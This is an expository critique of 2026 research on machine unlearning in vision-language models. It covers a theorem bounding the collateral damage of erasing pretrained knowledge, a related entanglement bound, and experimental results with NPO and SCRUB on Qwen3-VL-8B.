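*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that process both images and text. It proves that fine-tuned knowledge can be removed without damage, but that removing pretrained knowledge causes some damage if certain assumptions hold. For fine-tuned knowledge, the developer can go back to the weights $\theta_0$ from before fine-tuning, which never contained the target.

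Pretrained knowledge is already in $\theta_0$, so forgetting requires moving away from it. Let $\gamma$ be the necessary drop in the target score. The proof rests on three assumptions:

1. Moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes the target score by at most $Kd$, so forgetting requires a move of at least $\gamma/K$.
2. The model is already nearly optimal on the retained concepts, so to first order a move of distance $d$ can improve their score by at most $\varepsilon_0 d$.
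3. A move of distance $d$ in *any* direction also carries a penalty of at least $\mu d^2/2$ on the retained score.

If $\varepsilon_0<\mu\gamma/2K$, the penalty outweighs the possible improvement, and the retained score must fall by at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}>0$$

With $K=1$, $\gamma=0.5$, $\mu=0.4$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.05$, for example, the minimum cost is 0.025.

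Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the third assumption is strong. It effectively rules out separability in advance. If some direction in the weights affected only the target, the retained score wouldn't change along it and the assumption would fail. Merullo and colleagues' work on memorized passages suggests that such directions may nearly exist for some narrow targets, since the loss on other text is almost flat along them. A similar bound for image generators in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) makes entanglement an explicit quantity, $\kappa$. If $\varepsilon$ measures how incomplete the erasure is and $\gamma$ now stands for the damage to neighboring concepts, then

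$$\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

where $L$ is a constant. Perfect erasure without damage is impossible if $\kappa$ is positive, but the bound disappears when $\kappa$ is zero. The results of thirteen unlearning methods were consistent with it.

Removing fine-tuned knowledge does no damage in Chew and colleagues' analysis, but they measure damage relative to $\theta_0$, so they don't count the loss of anything useful that the model learned during fine-tuning. In TOFU, going back to $\theta_0$ would remove the authors in the forget set, but also all the authors in the retain set.

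Their experiments compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones that they taught to two models by fine-tuning. Under the same NPO training, accuracy on the invented concepts collapsed within one pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones fell much more slowly. This agrees with Deeb and Roger's finding that two of their three methods removed fine-tuned birthdays much better than pretrained facts. But the theorem is about how much unlearning damages the knowledge a model should keep, and a slower decline doesn't measure that.

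Chew and colleagues also tested nine methods on 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the SCRUB method lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions with images of the target concepts from 88.8% to 3.1%. On retained concepts it fell only from 86.7% to 84.1%, and on text-only questions about them it rose from 85.3% to 87.0%. The original model evidently still had room to improve on the retained concepts, contrary to the spirit of the second assumption. Training on the retain set may therefore have hidden some of the damage from forgetting. Comparing SCRUB with a model trained only on the retain set would show how much. SCRUB's forgetting was also incomplete, since the model still answered 41% of text-only questions about the target concepts correctly.
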